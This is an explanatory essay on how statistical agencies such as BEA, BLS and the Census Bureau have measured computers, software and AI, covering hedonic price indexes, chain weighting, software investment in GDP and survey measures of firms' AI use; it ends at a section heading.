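# How Statistical Agencies Measured New Technologies, from Computers to AI

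## What an official statistical series is and how one begins

An official statistical series is a quantity that a public body measures in the same way at regular intervals, so that people can compare its values over time. Examples include the monthly unemployment rate and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. Legislatures use these figures to draw up budgets, and central banks use them to set interest rates. A figure for a single quarter is of little use to either without earlier figures measured the same way.

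New technologies make that consistency hard to maintain. Statistical offices have had to fit computers, software, online shopping, gig work and now artificial intelligence into questionnaires and definitions that predate them. Each time, they first had to decide what to count, and the published figures depend on those decisions. With computers, one question was whether the price has fallen if this year's model costs as much as last year's but runs twice as fast. With software, it was whether programs that a bank's programmers write for the bank's own use are an investment, like a new building, or a running cost, like electricity. With AI, it is whether a firm "uses AI" if one employee drafts emails with a chatbot.

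### Agencies and their sources

A statistical agency is a public body that produces official figures. US law reserves the term for executive-branch bodies that mainly gather, process or analyze information for "statistical purposes". The National Academies, in *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025), illustrate this phrase with income. A statistical agency may ask people what they earn to compute the median or the poverty rate, while a welfare office may ask the same thing to decide whether a particular family gets food assistance. The law generally bars the statistical agency from using its data for decisions like the welfare office's, so it can promise respondents that an honest answer will not be used against them.

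The United States has 16 recognized statistical agencies and units. The most important here are the Census Bureau, which surveys firms and households; the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which measures prices and employment; and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP. Many other countries give most of this work to a single office, such as the UK's Office for National Statistics. In the US, a Chief Statistician in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, coordinates the agencies. The agencies publish on schedules they set in advance, and under National Academies standards, no political official should have to approve the statistical content first. They have less freedom over what to ask, because OMB must approve the questions.

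Agencies produce statistics mainly from surveys and administrative records. In a survey, an agency asks people or firms questions. Administrative records are created for another purpose, such as collecting taxes or issuing building permits. They often cover nearly everyone and require no extra time from the people or firms they cover, but they contain only what the program needed. A tax office, for example, has little reason to record whether a firm used a chatbot. A survey can cover almost any subject, provided people reply. Response rates have fallen over the past decade, which has pushed agencies toward records and data from private companies.

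BEA builds the national accounts, the system of linked tables from which GDP is calculated, mostly by adapting data that others collected. It runs only a few surveys of its own, on international trade in services and on direct investment across borders. Arora (2025), BEA's director, counts more than 600 sources from over 200 organizations, about half of them federal. These data never fit the accounts perfectly. *Principal Source Data* (2019) sorts them into five grades, from comprehensive counts that need little adjustment down to "trend-based" figures, which BEA's economists project from earlier estimates when they have no data. A technology can therefore be included in the totals for years without a line of its own, because none of the organizations that collect the data has asked about it separately.

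### GDP, deflators and real spending

GDP is the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up sales to final users, the incomes that production generates, or the value that each producer adds. All three methods avoid double counting. A baker's flour does not count separately, since the price of the bread already includes it. The baker's oven does count, because it lasts for years and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) treats its purchase as investment. Statisticians therefore have to decide whether each new kind of business spending is an input like flour or an investment like the oven, and GDP is larger if they count it as investment. According to the *NIPA Handbook*, BEA's manual for the US national accounts, software has counted as investment since 1999.

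GDP in current money also rises when prices rise, even if the economy produces nothing more. To remove that effect, statisticians divide spending by a price index, which in this role they call a deflator:

real spending = current spending ÷ (price index ÷ 100)

The price index equals 100 in a chosen reference year. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods*, spending on a product is $14 and its price index is 112, so real spending is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50. If spending in the reference year was $10, current-dollar spending has grown by 40 percent and real spending by 25 percent.

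Now suppose the product is a computer, and a statistician who accounts for its greater speed puts the index at 80 instead of 112. Real spending becomes $14 ÷ 0.80, or $17.50, and growth becomes 75 percent. Receipts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a judgment about price. The choice of deflator can therefore change an industry's measured growth. BEA deflates each detailed component of GDP with its own index where it can, then combines the results, so a disputed index for one product affects the total in proportion to that product's weight.

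### Samples, weights and reference periods

An agency usually surveys a sample and gives each member a weight, the number of firms or people that member represents. A firm with a 1 percent chance of selection has a weight of 100, while a very large firm that is certain to be selected has a weight of 1.

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks and uses as its main source on firms' AI use, shows the practice on a large scale. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it draws about 1.2 million businesses a year and splits them into six panels of about 200,000, each surveyed once every twelve weeks. Most do not reply, and for the first round of a sample year the Bureau planned on about 26,500 responses from roughly 213,000 firms, or one in eight. It then raises the weights of the firms that answered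 so that they also represent firms of similar size in the same state or industry that did not.

That adjustment corrects for an imbalance in the size, location or industry of the firms that respond. I know of no way it could correct for an imbalance related to the technology itself. If firms that are keen on AI are more likely to respond than otherwise similar firms, the estimate will be too high.

 

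The published margin of error covers only sampling error, which arises because the Bureau surveys some firms rather than all of them. If half the sampled firms give a certain answer and the standard error is half a percentage point, the Bureau reports with 90 percent confidence that the true share lies between 49.2 and 50.8 percent. This range does not account for firms that misunderstood the question, and in the history of technology statistics such misunderstandings have often mattered more than sampling error.

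Weighting also affects what a percentage measures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that draws on BTOS, estimates that 18 percent of US firms were using AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. With each firm weighted by its number of employees, the figure is 32 percent, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The weighted figure is the share of employees who work at firms that use AI, whether or not they use it themselves.

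The reference period is the time a question covers. One BTOS question is about AI use during a particular two weeks, and others are about the last six months. A firm that tried an AI tool in the spring and then dropped it might count as a user under the longer period and as a non-user under the shorter one.

### How a question gets into a survey

Agencies rarely build a new survey for a new technology. Apart from one survey of manufacturers, the Census Bureau has had no dedicated business survey of technology use, so its researchers add new content to existing questionnaires. They often do this through a supplement, a set of extra questions added temporarily to a running survey. The Bureau's first AI supplement ran in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) from December 2023 to February 2024. Public documents record each stage of the second, which went to firms two years later.

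Census staff started with the concept to be measured. The first supplement had covered AI in "producing goods or services", and they suspected that this missed much of the use of AI, including its use in accounting or marketing and workers' informal use of chatbots, which they believed to be more common than formal use by the business. They drafted questions on both. They also considered a question on specific applications of AI but left it out to keep the form short.

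The next step is cognitive testing, in which interviewers check how people understand a draft question before the agency uses it. The Census Bureau's *Generic Information Collection Request* for the AI questions proposed up to 30 interviews in two rounds. Each respondent would work through the draft online while talking to an interviewer, and staff would revise the wording between rounds. Recruiters would favor firms that had already reported using AI but include a few that had not. Thirty interviews are too few to estimate how many firms will misread a question, but they can reveal misreadings and the reasons for them. Even this small test needed OMB's permission, and the request estimated that it would take 27 hours of the public's time.

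Clearance is the stage specific to the US. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency must normally invite public comment for 60 days, then for another 30, and get OMB's approval before it puts a standard set of questions to the public. *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act* says most agencies allow six to nine months. OMB can authorize an emergency collection without the comment periods in limited circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information*.

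The central document is a "supporting statement", in which the agency justifies collecting the data. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) explains why the data are needed, which other agencies the Bureau consulted, and how it avoided duplicating a BLS survey. Much of it concerns "burden", the time respondents spend answering. The Bureau's system recorded an average of 5.8 minutes for the core questions, but respondents estimated about ten, and the Bureau used ten. The total for a year of responses, with the supplement in one of the four rounds, is 132,500 hours. At an accountant's average wage, that time is worth about $5.5 million, while the government spends roughly $2.2 million running the survey.

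The Census Bureau published its 60-day notice on December 18, 2024, and received no comments. It had planned to test the AI questions between January and March 2025, but OMB had put the testing request on hold, so the Bureau submitted questions it described as "proposed but untested". OMB approved the package on May 29, on condition that the Bureau send the final wording after testing. The test interviews ended on June 20, according to the Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), and the final questionnaire followed in July.

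The Bureau planned to begin collection on October 6, but a federal shutdown that began on October 1 delayed the start until November 17. Collection ended on February 8, 2026, and the Bureau published the results on April 23, sixteen months after the first notice, even though the supplement reused many questions from an earlier one. The shutdown also left a permanent gap in the main survey, because the Bureau collected nothing for three two-week periods and will not ask firms about them later.

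Revision is the last stage, and it works differently in surveys and in the national accounts. BEA publishes an "advance" estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends, then a second and a third estimate over the next two months. It also publishes an annual update and, about every five years, a comprehensive update. Each round uses fuller data, which is why BEA says that revisions do not reflect errors. In a comprehensive update, BEA can also change definitions and recalculate figures many years back. A survey agency cannot go back and ask firms in 2023 a question it wrote in 2025, so the answers to a poorly worded question stay in the record.

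A statistical series begins when an agency repeats a question unchanged, rather than asking it once in a supplement. The Census Bureau set out to do this in the autumn of 2023, when it added a short AI question to the core of its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) and put it to firms every two weeks.

### Six things to measure about a technology

Before an agency can ask on a form how big AI is, someone has to choose which aspect of the technology to measure. Each of the following cases concerns one such aspect.

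| What the agency measures | What it has to decide | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| Price | How much of a price change reflects a better product | Computers |
| Investment | Whether spending creates a lasting asset | Software, then data and AI |
| Sales made through it | Which orders count as online | E-commerce |
| Work arranged by it | Which jobs count, and whether workers recognize them in the question | Gig work |
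| Use | Who must use it, for what, and how recently | AI in firms and among workers |
| Effects | What would have happened without it | AI and employment |

The final questionnaire for the second AI supplement, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), has separate items on whether a business used AI, what it bought or changed in order to use it, and how AI affected its total employment. These can vary independently. A firm whose staff draft emails with a free chatbot could truthfully report use, no purchases and no change in employment. The employment item is the hardest to answer well. A manager can remember whether the firm bought cloud storage, but has to estimate how many people it would have employed without AI.

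## Adjusting prices for quality: computers

In 2004 a typical $1,200 desktop computer had 1 gigabyte of memory and a 60-gigabyte hard drive. By 2010, $1,200 could buy 8 gigabytes of memory and a 700-gigabyte drive. BLS's *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) uses these two machines to show why computers are hard to price. Computers had clearly become cheaper even though the price tag was the same.

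It is hard to tell how much cheaper computers became between 2004 and 2010. A computer with eight times the memory is not eight times as useful, and nobody could buy the 2010 machine in 2004, so it has no earlier price to compare. A quality-adjusted price index, which treats a better product sold at the same price as a fall in price, has to estimate that missing price.

An index that ignores quality can get the direction of price changes wrong. According to figures in Gordon's *Computer Processors and Peripherals* (1990), the average mainframe, a large shared computer used by firms and governments, sold for about $420,000 in 1955 and $968,000 in 1984. Gordon estimated that the price of a given amount of computing power fell by about 20 percent a year over roughly the same period.

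### The index that stayed at 100

Until December 1985, BEA set its price index for computers to 100 in every year. Wasshausen and Moulton (2006), who both worked at BEA, explain in *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP* that the agency had no acceptable index. BLS, which supplies many of BEA's price indexes, did not publish one for computers until 1991, although it published hundreds for less important kinds of machinery.

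With the index fixed at 100, real spending on computers always equaled current-dollar spending. If a bank replaced a $1 million mainframe with a new $1 million mainframe that ran ten times as fast, the national accounts showed the same real investment for both purchases. If it instead bought a machine as fast as the old one for $200,000, they showed an 80 percent drop in real investment.

### How a regression becomes a price index

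BEA worked with IBM, then a leading computer manufacturer, on a replacement. They used a hedonic regression, a statistical estimate of how much each characteristic of a product adds to its price. A. T. Court had applied the technique to cars in the late 1930s. He called it "hedonic" because he wanted an index to reflect the "welfare and happiness" that people got from faster and roomier cars. The economist Zvi Griliches made the case for it to government statisticians in 1961.

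Most studies of computers, including Gordon's, use an equation like this one:

log(price) = constant + b₁ × log(speed) + b₂ × log(memory) + year effect + error

The economist collects the prices and specifications of many models over several years and fits the regression to them. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ show how price rises with speed and memory among the models on sale. The year effect is the part of the price change that the characteristics do not explain, and it is used to calculate the quality-adjusted index.

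Suppose a computer sold for $2,000 last year. This year's model also costs $2,000 and has the same memory, but it is twice as fast, and the coefficient on speed is 0.5. At last year's prices, a machine twice as fast would have cost 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much, which is $2,828. Buyers now pay $2,000 for it, so the index falls 29 percent, from 100 to 70.7 (2,000 ÷ 2,828 × 100). Real spending on one computer rises from $2,000 to $2,828. Under BEA's old method, it would have stayed at $2,000.

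The result depends heavily on the coefficient. With 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same computer would have become only 19 percent cheaper, and with 1.0 its price would have halved.

According to Strassner and Wasshausen (2021), in *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*, BEA and IBM used reported prices where they had them and used the regression coefficients to estimate what other models would have cost in the base year. Gordon calls this the imputation method. They did not take the index directly from the regression's year effects.

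They did this for five types of equipment: processors, disk drives, printers, displays and tape drives. The characteristics included speed and memory. The estimates covered 1972 to 1984, and BEA used other studies to carry the index back to 1969. For earlier years it held the price constant, so the index still showed no price change for much of the computer's early history. In 1991 BEA extended the index back to 1959.

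BEA's new price index for business investment in computers and related equipment fell by an average of 16.9 percent a year from 1959 to 2005, according to Wasshausen and Moulton. Other researchers found similar rates. *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP* (Landefeld and Grimm 2000) lists more than a dozen estimates for different machines and periods, ranging from 14 to 40 percent a year.

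A regression can adjust only for the characteristics and products included in its data. The original BEA index covered mainframes but not minicomputers or personal computers. Gordon found that mainframes made up 97 percent of the value of US computer purchases in 1969 but 46 percent in 1984, so the index covered less than half the market by the time BEA published it. In 1987 BEA added a price index for personal computers, based on the prices of IBM's PCs and BEA staff's judgment about other makers' models.

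### Why not follow the same model over time?

The older way to hold quality constant is to use a matched-model index, which prices the identical product every month. It needs no regression and works well for standardized products such as strawberries, the example Landefeld and Grimm use.

A new computer model has no earlier price, so a matched-model index leaves it out until its second month on sale. The index in effect assumes that the new model's arrival changed prices as much as the old models' prices changed. That assumption is reasonable if sellers mark down old models enough to compete with the new one, but Gordon gives two reasons why it may fail. Sellers may discount old models but report the list price to the statisticians, or they may keep the old price and let sales dwindle to nothing.

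A matched-model index works very well when the data are good enough. Ana Aizcorbe, Carol Corrado and Mark Doms built one for personal computers from quarterly prices and sales, updating the weights each quarter, and compared it with a hedonic index for the same machines. Landefeld and Grimm report the results, along with Ernst Berndt and Neal Rappaport's figures for the average price paid.

| Average change per year, percent | Desktop | Notebook |
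|---|---|---|
| Average price, no quality adjustment (1995–99) | −8.7 | −4.6 |
| Matched models (1994–98) | −30.6 | −24.6 |
| Hedonic (1994–98) | −31.0 | −26.3 |

I think this is the best evidence that the fall in computer prices was not an artifact of hedonic regressions. The matched-model index does not estimate the value of speed or memory, yet it fell nearly as fast as the hedonic index. It did so because buyers would not pay last year's price for last year's computer once a better one was on sale. But a matched-model index needs frequent price data and up-to-date sales figures for a large share of the market, which statistical agencies often lack.

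In practice, agencies mix the methods. BLS matches models in its producer price index, which tracks what producers receive, and adjusts the price when a producer changes a product. Where it can, it asks the producer what the change cost. If a nail goes from $1.25 to $2.00 and the producer reports that 50 cents of the increase is for rustproofing, BLS records a 20 percent price increase rather than 60 percent. Computers change too quickly for this to work well, so BLS used a regression to value the improvements.

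In the 2011 version, BLS staff collected 2,022 desktop configurations from manufacturers' websites and estimated that each extra gigabyte of memory added $25.77 to the price. If a manufacturer increased the memory of a $1,000 computer from 2.5 to 4 gigabytes without changing the price, BLS would subtract $38.66 from the price and record a fall of about 3.9 percent.

BLS also used regressions in the consumer price index (CPI), but only from January 1998 to September 2003. BLS considered the work a success, but it judged the adjustments for chip speed unreliable and never applied them, and computer parts were changing faster than it could keep up with. It then switched to looking up part prices online. It kept 250 to 300 component prices for desktops, updated monthly. It also told its price collectors to move to a newer computer every six months, even if the old one was still on sale. Wasshausen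 and Moulton cite evidence that pricing the parts gives results similar to a regression.

### Denison's objections

Edward Denison, who had once run BEA's national accounts, thought the agency should not use the IBM index at all. He debated the question with Hulten and colleagues in *Panel Discussion*, a few years after BEA adopted the index. He pointed out that the computer deflator had fallen by 91 percent between 1973 and 1988, while prices in the rest of the business economy had more than doubled. Adding computers to the accounts made recent growth look much better, and he did not trust the improvement.

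Denison, who called the index "neither fish nor fowl", objected that it compared what computers could do and ignored what it took to run them. For example, two new models might each do twice the work of an old one, but one might need half as much labor as the old model and the other twice as much. Output per worker would be four times as high with the first as with the second, but the index would count them as the same amount of capital. Denison also argued that as computers got cheaper, people bought them for less important uses, and that many owners never used most of the features counted in the index.

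Denison preferred to link old and new models by their prices when both were on sale. For studies of economic growth, he wanted to deflate all investment by consumer prices, so that investment would measure the consumption people gave up to invest.

Griliches, who was on the same panel, disagreed with most of this. He said statisticians already adjust the price of coffee when a producer changes the amount of chicory in it, and saw no difference in principle between chicory and the size of a disk. Better upholstery has a market price because some drivers care about it, even if others do not. Deflating by consumer prices would not remove the problem, because someone would still have to adjust the prices of cars and home computers for quality.

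Griliches accepted that one index cannot represent buyers with very different needs, but he thought the resulting error usually understated progress. If a computer more powerful than any before it comes out at exactly the price the regression would have predicted, the index shows no price change, even though nobody could have bought that computer at any price a year earlier.

Another panelist, Charles Hulten, suggested that the two sides were answering different questions. Griliches wanted to know how much technology had improved. Denison wanted to know how much economic growth the improvement had caused, including through the extra investment it led to. This seems to me to explain their dispute over capital, but it doesn't answer Denison's objection about unimportant uses. A later change in how BEA weighted the index dealt with much of that objection.

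### Fixed weights and chain weights

Denison and Griliches did agree that BEA was combining the computer index with other prices in the wrong way, whatever the merits of the index itself.

At the time, BEA calculated real output by valuing every year's production at the prices of a single base year, 1982. This causes little error if prices move roughly together, but large errors if one price collapses.

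An imaginary economy spends $1 billion on computers and $99 billion on everything else in the base year. Ten years later, computing costs 90 percent less and spending has not changed, so the economy buys ten times as much computing. At base-year prices that computing is worth $10 billion out of $109 billion, or 9 percent of output, although it still accounts for only 1 percent of spending. If computing then grows by 20 percent in a year, it adds 1.8 percentage points to growth measured at base-year prices, compared with 0.2 points at current prices.

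The true distortion was smaller but still large. Denison calculated that by 1988 computers had about three and one-third times as much weight in real output as in actual spending.

Before the base year, the error was in the opposite direction. Gordon (1987), in *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices*, compared BEA's computer price index with its deflator for the whole category of office, computing and accounting machinery. The computer index fell by 13.1 percent a year between 1969 and 1982, but the deflator fell by only 3.5 percent. Between 1957 and 1971, computer prices fell by 29 percent and the prices of the other machines in the category rose by 8 percent, yet the deflator for the two together rose by 157 percent.

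This happened because computers in those years cost several times as much as in 1982, so their price index was far above 100. As firms bought more computers and fewer adding machines, the average index moved up toward that of computers, even though computer prices were falling.

BEA fixed this in the comprehensive update released in January 1996 by switching to chain weights. To measure growth from 1997 to 1998, for example, BEA calculates it once with 1997 prices and once with 1998 prices, then takes the geometric mean. It does the same for each pair of adjacent years and multiplies the results together to get a series.

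The switch to chain weights lowered measured growth in real GDP by half a percentage point a year for the expansion from early 1991 to mid-1995, according to Landefeld and Grimm. Computers accounted for about three-fifths of the reduction. Chain weights also address much of Denison's complaint about unimportant uses, because extra computers that people buy only because prices have fallen now count at roughly the lower price.

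### Did quality adjustment inflate GDP?

The question came back in the late 1990s, when US growth picked up and inflation stayed low. Some observers suspected hedonic indexes were responsible, especially since many other countries did not use them.

Landefeld and Grimm replied for BEA that business investment in computers and software accounted for only 0.4 points of the rise in real GDP growth, from 2.8 percent a year in 1973–95 to 4.2 percent in 1995–99. The 1985 change of method could not explain the faster growth, because BEA had also recalculated the earlier years with the new method. To find how much quality adjustment added to growth, they compared BEA's index for personal computers, which fell 33.3 percent a year, with the average price of a PC, which fell 7.7 percent. Given the weight of computers in GDP, the difference added at most a quarter of a point a year.

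Wasshausen and Moulton repeated the exercise for 2001–05. The average price fell by 4.9 percent a year and BEA's index by 16.4 percent, a gap of 11.5 points. Final sales of computers were about 0.8 percent of GDP, so the effect was 11.5 × 0.008, or a little under 0.1 percentage point a year.

Both pairs of authors were defending their own agency's work, but their arithmetic is easy to check. Hedonic indexes covered about a fifth of GDP, and nearly half of that was rent. For rent, clothing and videocassette recorders, the method made measured prices rise faster. The reply does not rule out a large effect on narrower figures. Gordon had pointed out in 1987 that computers barely moved the price index for the whole economy but mattered a great deal for investment and for productivity in manufacturing.

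One criticism did lead BEA to change its figures. It had adjusted computer prices for quality but not the prices of the chips inside them, so it credited computer makers with progress that chipmakers had made. If the chips were imported, it credited the United States with foreign productivity gains. BEA introduced quality-adjusted prices for semiconductors in January 1996.

Other countries adopted the method later, and some used BEA's index instead of building their own. Wasshausen and Moulton report that by 2006 several were regularly using it to deflate their computer imports and investment. The effect on GDP depends on where a country gets its computers. If it imports nearly all of them, a falling price raises real investment and real imports by about the same amount. Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP, so real GDP hardly changes. Landefeld and Grimm also warned against judging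 the effect from countries that still used fixed weights, as most did in 2000, because fixed weights would exaggerate it.

Economists still disagree about whether the official figures overstate or understate progress. Byrne and Corrado (2017), in *ICT Asset Prices*, estimate that prices of computing equipment other than PCs fell by 9.9 percent a year from 2008 to 2015, compared with 1.8 percent in BEA's data. By contrast, Young (2025), in *Dark Matter*, studies industries that buy computer and electronic inputs. Young infers from the behavior of their prices and sales that their quality-adjusted output has been growing more slowly than the official figures show.

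### The price of AI services

AI companies mostly charge for access to their models by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. New models often launch at about the same price as the older models they outperform, and the older models' prices tend not to change. A matched-model index does worst in this situation.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used posted prices for text and code AI models from January 2025 to July 2026 to calculate a matched-model index and a hedonic index. The matched-model index fell by 7 percent a year, while the hedonic index fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline in the hedonic index came from better models. Half of that decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the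 data. The hedonic index did not fall from January to July 2026.

The weak point is the measure of quality. Anyone can look up a computer's clock speed, but AI models are scored on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that go out of date as models come to answer them all correctly. Zhu used a statistical model from educational testing to combine 64 benchmarks into one capability score, with ten of them linking older AI models to newer ones. Six of those ten showed a pattern that could mean the questions had leaked into training data.

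Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of models but changed the index a lot. The main estimate of the yearly price fall dropped from 40 percent to 29, with an interval that included no fall. A version that took the capability scores at face value dropped from 59 percent to 32. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, but benchmarks rank models much more reliably than they measure the differences between them.

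Denison's objection about labor also has a counterpart here. A price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model needs to finish a job, and a model that reasons at length can need a great many. Zhu tried to calculate the price of a completed task but had too little data to establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price.

Other studies estimate much faster price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and other studies that Zhu reviews report factors from nine to nine hundred. These studies track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. That is useful for someone who needs exactly that score, but a deflator has to cover everything people buy, including the newest and most expensive models. Zhu's list prices also may not reflect unpublished discounts for large customers.

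Some researchers have extended quality adjustment from prices to output. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, estimates that quality-adjusted "AI GDP" grew by more than 2,500 percent in both 2024 and 2025, counting new data centers, better chips and better algorithms. If GDP were measured with a fixed base year, AI growing at that rate would soon outweigh the rest of the economy. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post, raises a more basic doubt, because GDP measures market transactions, which depend on what buyers want as well as on what the technology can do.

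The US consumer price index for software and accessories uses matched models with no hedonic adjustment. From November 2025 to March 2026, it rose at an annual rate of 73 percent after decades of decline. In the Federal Reserve note *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) argue that part of the rise may be measurement error, because software companies were adding AI features as they raised prices. Higher prices for flash drives, which are in the same category, explain another part.

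They used benchmark gains between successive AI models to approximate the improvement. In one scenario, that adjustment and a correction for the flash drives together removed well over half of the increase. The illustration is rough, since a model's gain on a benchmark may matter little to someone using the model in a spreadsheet.

No statistical agency appears to publish a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. The closest thing to an official figure comes from the OECD, whose indicators show prices falling by about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025. In an April 2026 draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues conclude that no existing official deflator captures the decline, and they construct a trial index. BLS has come nearest with its work on cloud computing, the rented computing power on which most AI services run. Two of its economists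 estimated hedonic models for cloud prices in 2023, as an experiment that the agency might adopt later.

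## What counts as investment: software, then data and AI

Business purchases of computers were always part of GDP, so the dispute over computers was about their price. With software, BEA first had to decide whether most business spending on it belonged in GDP, and until October 1999 it excluded that spending. The rule change raised GDP for 1998 by $151.9 billion, or about 1.7 percent, with no change in actual production.

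### The asset boundary

The asset boundary separates investments, like the baker's oven, from inputs, like the flour. Most countries take it from the System of National Accounts (SNA), guidelines that the United Nations, the OECD, the IMF, the World Bank and the European Commission publish jointly. Under the 1993 edition, quoted in *Report of the OECD Task Force on Software Measurement* (Lequiller, Ahmad and colleagues, 2002), software is a fixed asset, like a machine, if an enterprise expects to use it in production for more than one year.

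Suppose a bank pays a software company $10 million for a program to run its branches. If statisticians treat the program as an input, the software company's value added rises by $10 million and the bank's falls by the same amount, so GDP does not change. If they treat it as investment, they do not deduct its cost from the bank's output, and GDP is $10 million higher. If the bank's own programmers write the program, there is no sale to record, so statisticians treat it as an asset the bank produced for itself and value it at what it cost to make.

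The extra $10 million appears in GDP only in the year of the purchase. If the program lasts five years and loses value evenly, it depreciates by $2 million a year, but GDP does not subtract depreciation. Net domestic product, which is GDP minus depreciation, would be $8 million higher in the first year and $2 million lower in each of the next four. Over the five years, total net domestic product is the same under either treatment.

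GDP already included government purchases of software as consumption, so moving them to investment adds nothing to the total. BEA does add each year's depreciation, as a partial measure of the services the software provides.

### The anomaly before 1999

Before the change, BEA counted software as investment only if it came with a computer or other equipment. The St. Louis Fed's *Putting Business Software Purchases into the National Accounts* (1999) explains how this rule went wrong. In the mainframe era, businesses generally bought hardware and software together, so all of it counted as investment. With minicomputers and personal computers, they bought more of their software separately, and BEA classified those purchases as inputs.

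If a firm bought a $2,500 computer with $500 of software installed, for example, the accounts showed $2,500 of investment. If it bought the same computer without the software for $2,000 and the software separately for $500, they showed $2,000. Buying the software separately therefore reduced measured investment and GDP, although the firm had the same equipment at the same cost.

*A Preview of the Comprehensive Revision* (Moulton, Parker and Seskin, BEA, August 1999) gave this inconsistency as one reason for the change. Other reasons were that software, like other investment goods, provides services for more than a year, and that the change would bring the US accounts closer to those of other countries. The 1993 SNA had widened the asset boundary to include mineral exploration, computer software, and artistic and literary originals (van de Ven 2022). BEA already counted mineral exploration,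 and it left databases and artistic works for later.

### How BEA estimated software spending

BEA began counting three types of software as investment on October 28, 1999, and published estimates back to 1959. Parker and Grimm describe the methods in *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* and estimate that software investment totaled $159 billion in 1998.

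| Type | What it is | Main evidence | Share of software investment, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepackaged | Standard programs sold or licensed to many buyers | Sellers' receipts | 26% |
| Custom | Programs that outsiders write or adapt for one customer | Sellers' receipts | 40% |
| Own-account | Programs that an organization writes for its own use | Programmers' numbers and pay | 34% |

BEA excluded maintenance and repair, including fixes for the "Y2K" date problem. It also excluded software that a manufacturer writes to build into equipment for sale, because the price of the equipment already includes it.

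For prepackaged and custom software, BEA started with the software industry's sales, added imports, and subtracted exports, household purchases, and software that went into other products. It counted the rest as investment by business or government.

Own-account software has no seller and no receipts, so BEA estimated what it cost to make:

own-account software = programmers and systems analysts × share of their time spent on new software × median pay × allowance for benefits and other costs

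BEA applied this method to whole industries, but it would work the same way for a single bank. If the bank has 1,000 programmers who earn $50,000 each, their wages total $50 million. BEA assumed that programmers spent half their time on new software, which leaves $25 million. If benefits add a fifth, labor costs come to $30 million. Other costs, such as rent, supplies and overhead, made up slightly more than half of the total in BEA's estimates, so the bank's own-account investment would be a little over $60 million.

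BEA's assumption that programmers spent half their time on new software had thin support. It drew on a study of 487 organizations in a 1981 book by Barry Boehm, a software engineer who had looked at mainframe programming. Boehm's figures pointed to 62 percent, but BEA chose 50, partly to signal that the number was rough and partly because anecdotal evidence suggested programmers were spending less time on new software. Parker and Grimm call the choice "plausible-but-arbitrary". Own-account software came to about $54 billion in 1998, so using 62 percent would have added roughly $13 billion.

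A second adjustment dealt with programmers who write software for sale. In industries such as manufacturing and business services, BEA counted programmers only up to 0.2 percent of the industry's workforce and assumed the rest made products for customers. Together, the two adjustments cut the estimate of business own-account software to roughly a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, according to *Information-Processing Equipment and Software in the National Accounts* (Grimm, Moulton and Wasshausen, 2005).

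BEA had even less data for the backcast, its estimate of what the new measure would have shown in earlier years. Detailed BLS figures on programmers were available only from 1985. For 1972 to 1984, BEA took the total number of programmers from a trade source. For 1959 to 1971, it assumed that own-account software had moved in line with business purchases of computers, so changes in the series during the 1960s reflect computer purchases, not measured changes in in-house programming. BEA also used computer purchases to project business own-account software for 1997 and 1998, because figures on programmers arrived at least two years late.

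### The effect on GDP

Seskin's *Improved Estimates of the National Income and Product Accounts*, published in December 1999, gives the final figures, in billions of dollars, for how much the new treatment of software added to GDP in selected years.

| | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 15.4 | 31.4 | 60.8 | 95.1 | 123.4 |
| Government | 4.3 | 8.7 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 28.5 |
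| Total added to GDP | 19.7 | 40.1 | 76.6 | 118.2 | 151.9 |

The Congressional Budget Office had earlier estimated that counting purchased software as investment would add a smaller amount to 1995 GDP, about $47 billion or 0.7 percent. It left out in-house software because nobody measured it. In August 1999 an *IndustryWeek* column, citing BEA's preview, reported that the change would add $115 billion, close to the final figure for 1996.

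The same column predicted that the change would raise real growth by about half a percentage point a year, which was much too high. The St. Louis Fed put the effect at about 0.1 point a year during the expansion that began in 1991, and Parker and Grimm credit software with 0.15 to 0.20 points a year in 1989–98. Counting more spending as investment raises the level of GDP every year, but it raises growth only to the extent that this spending grows faster than the rest of GDP. Software spending grew fast, but the software price index fell by only 1.6 percent a year in the 1990s expansion, compared with 19.3 percent for computers, so real software investment grew less than many people expected.

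The effect on net domestic product was much smaller. Seskin's tables show $125.7 billion of software depreciation in 1998, which leaves an increase of about $26 billion, or 0.3 percent of GDP. BEA assumed a service life of only three years for prepackaged programs and five years for other types, so most of what the revision added to GDP in a given year went to replacing software that firms already had.

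### Pay as a stand-in for price

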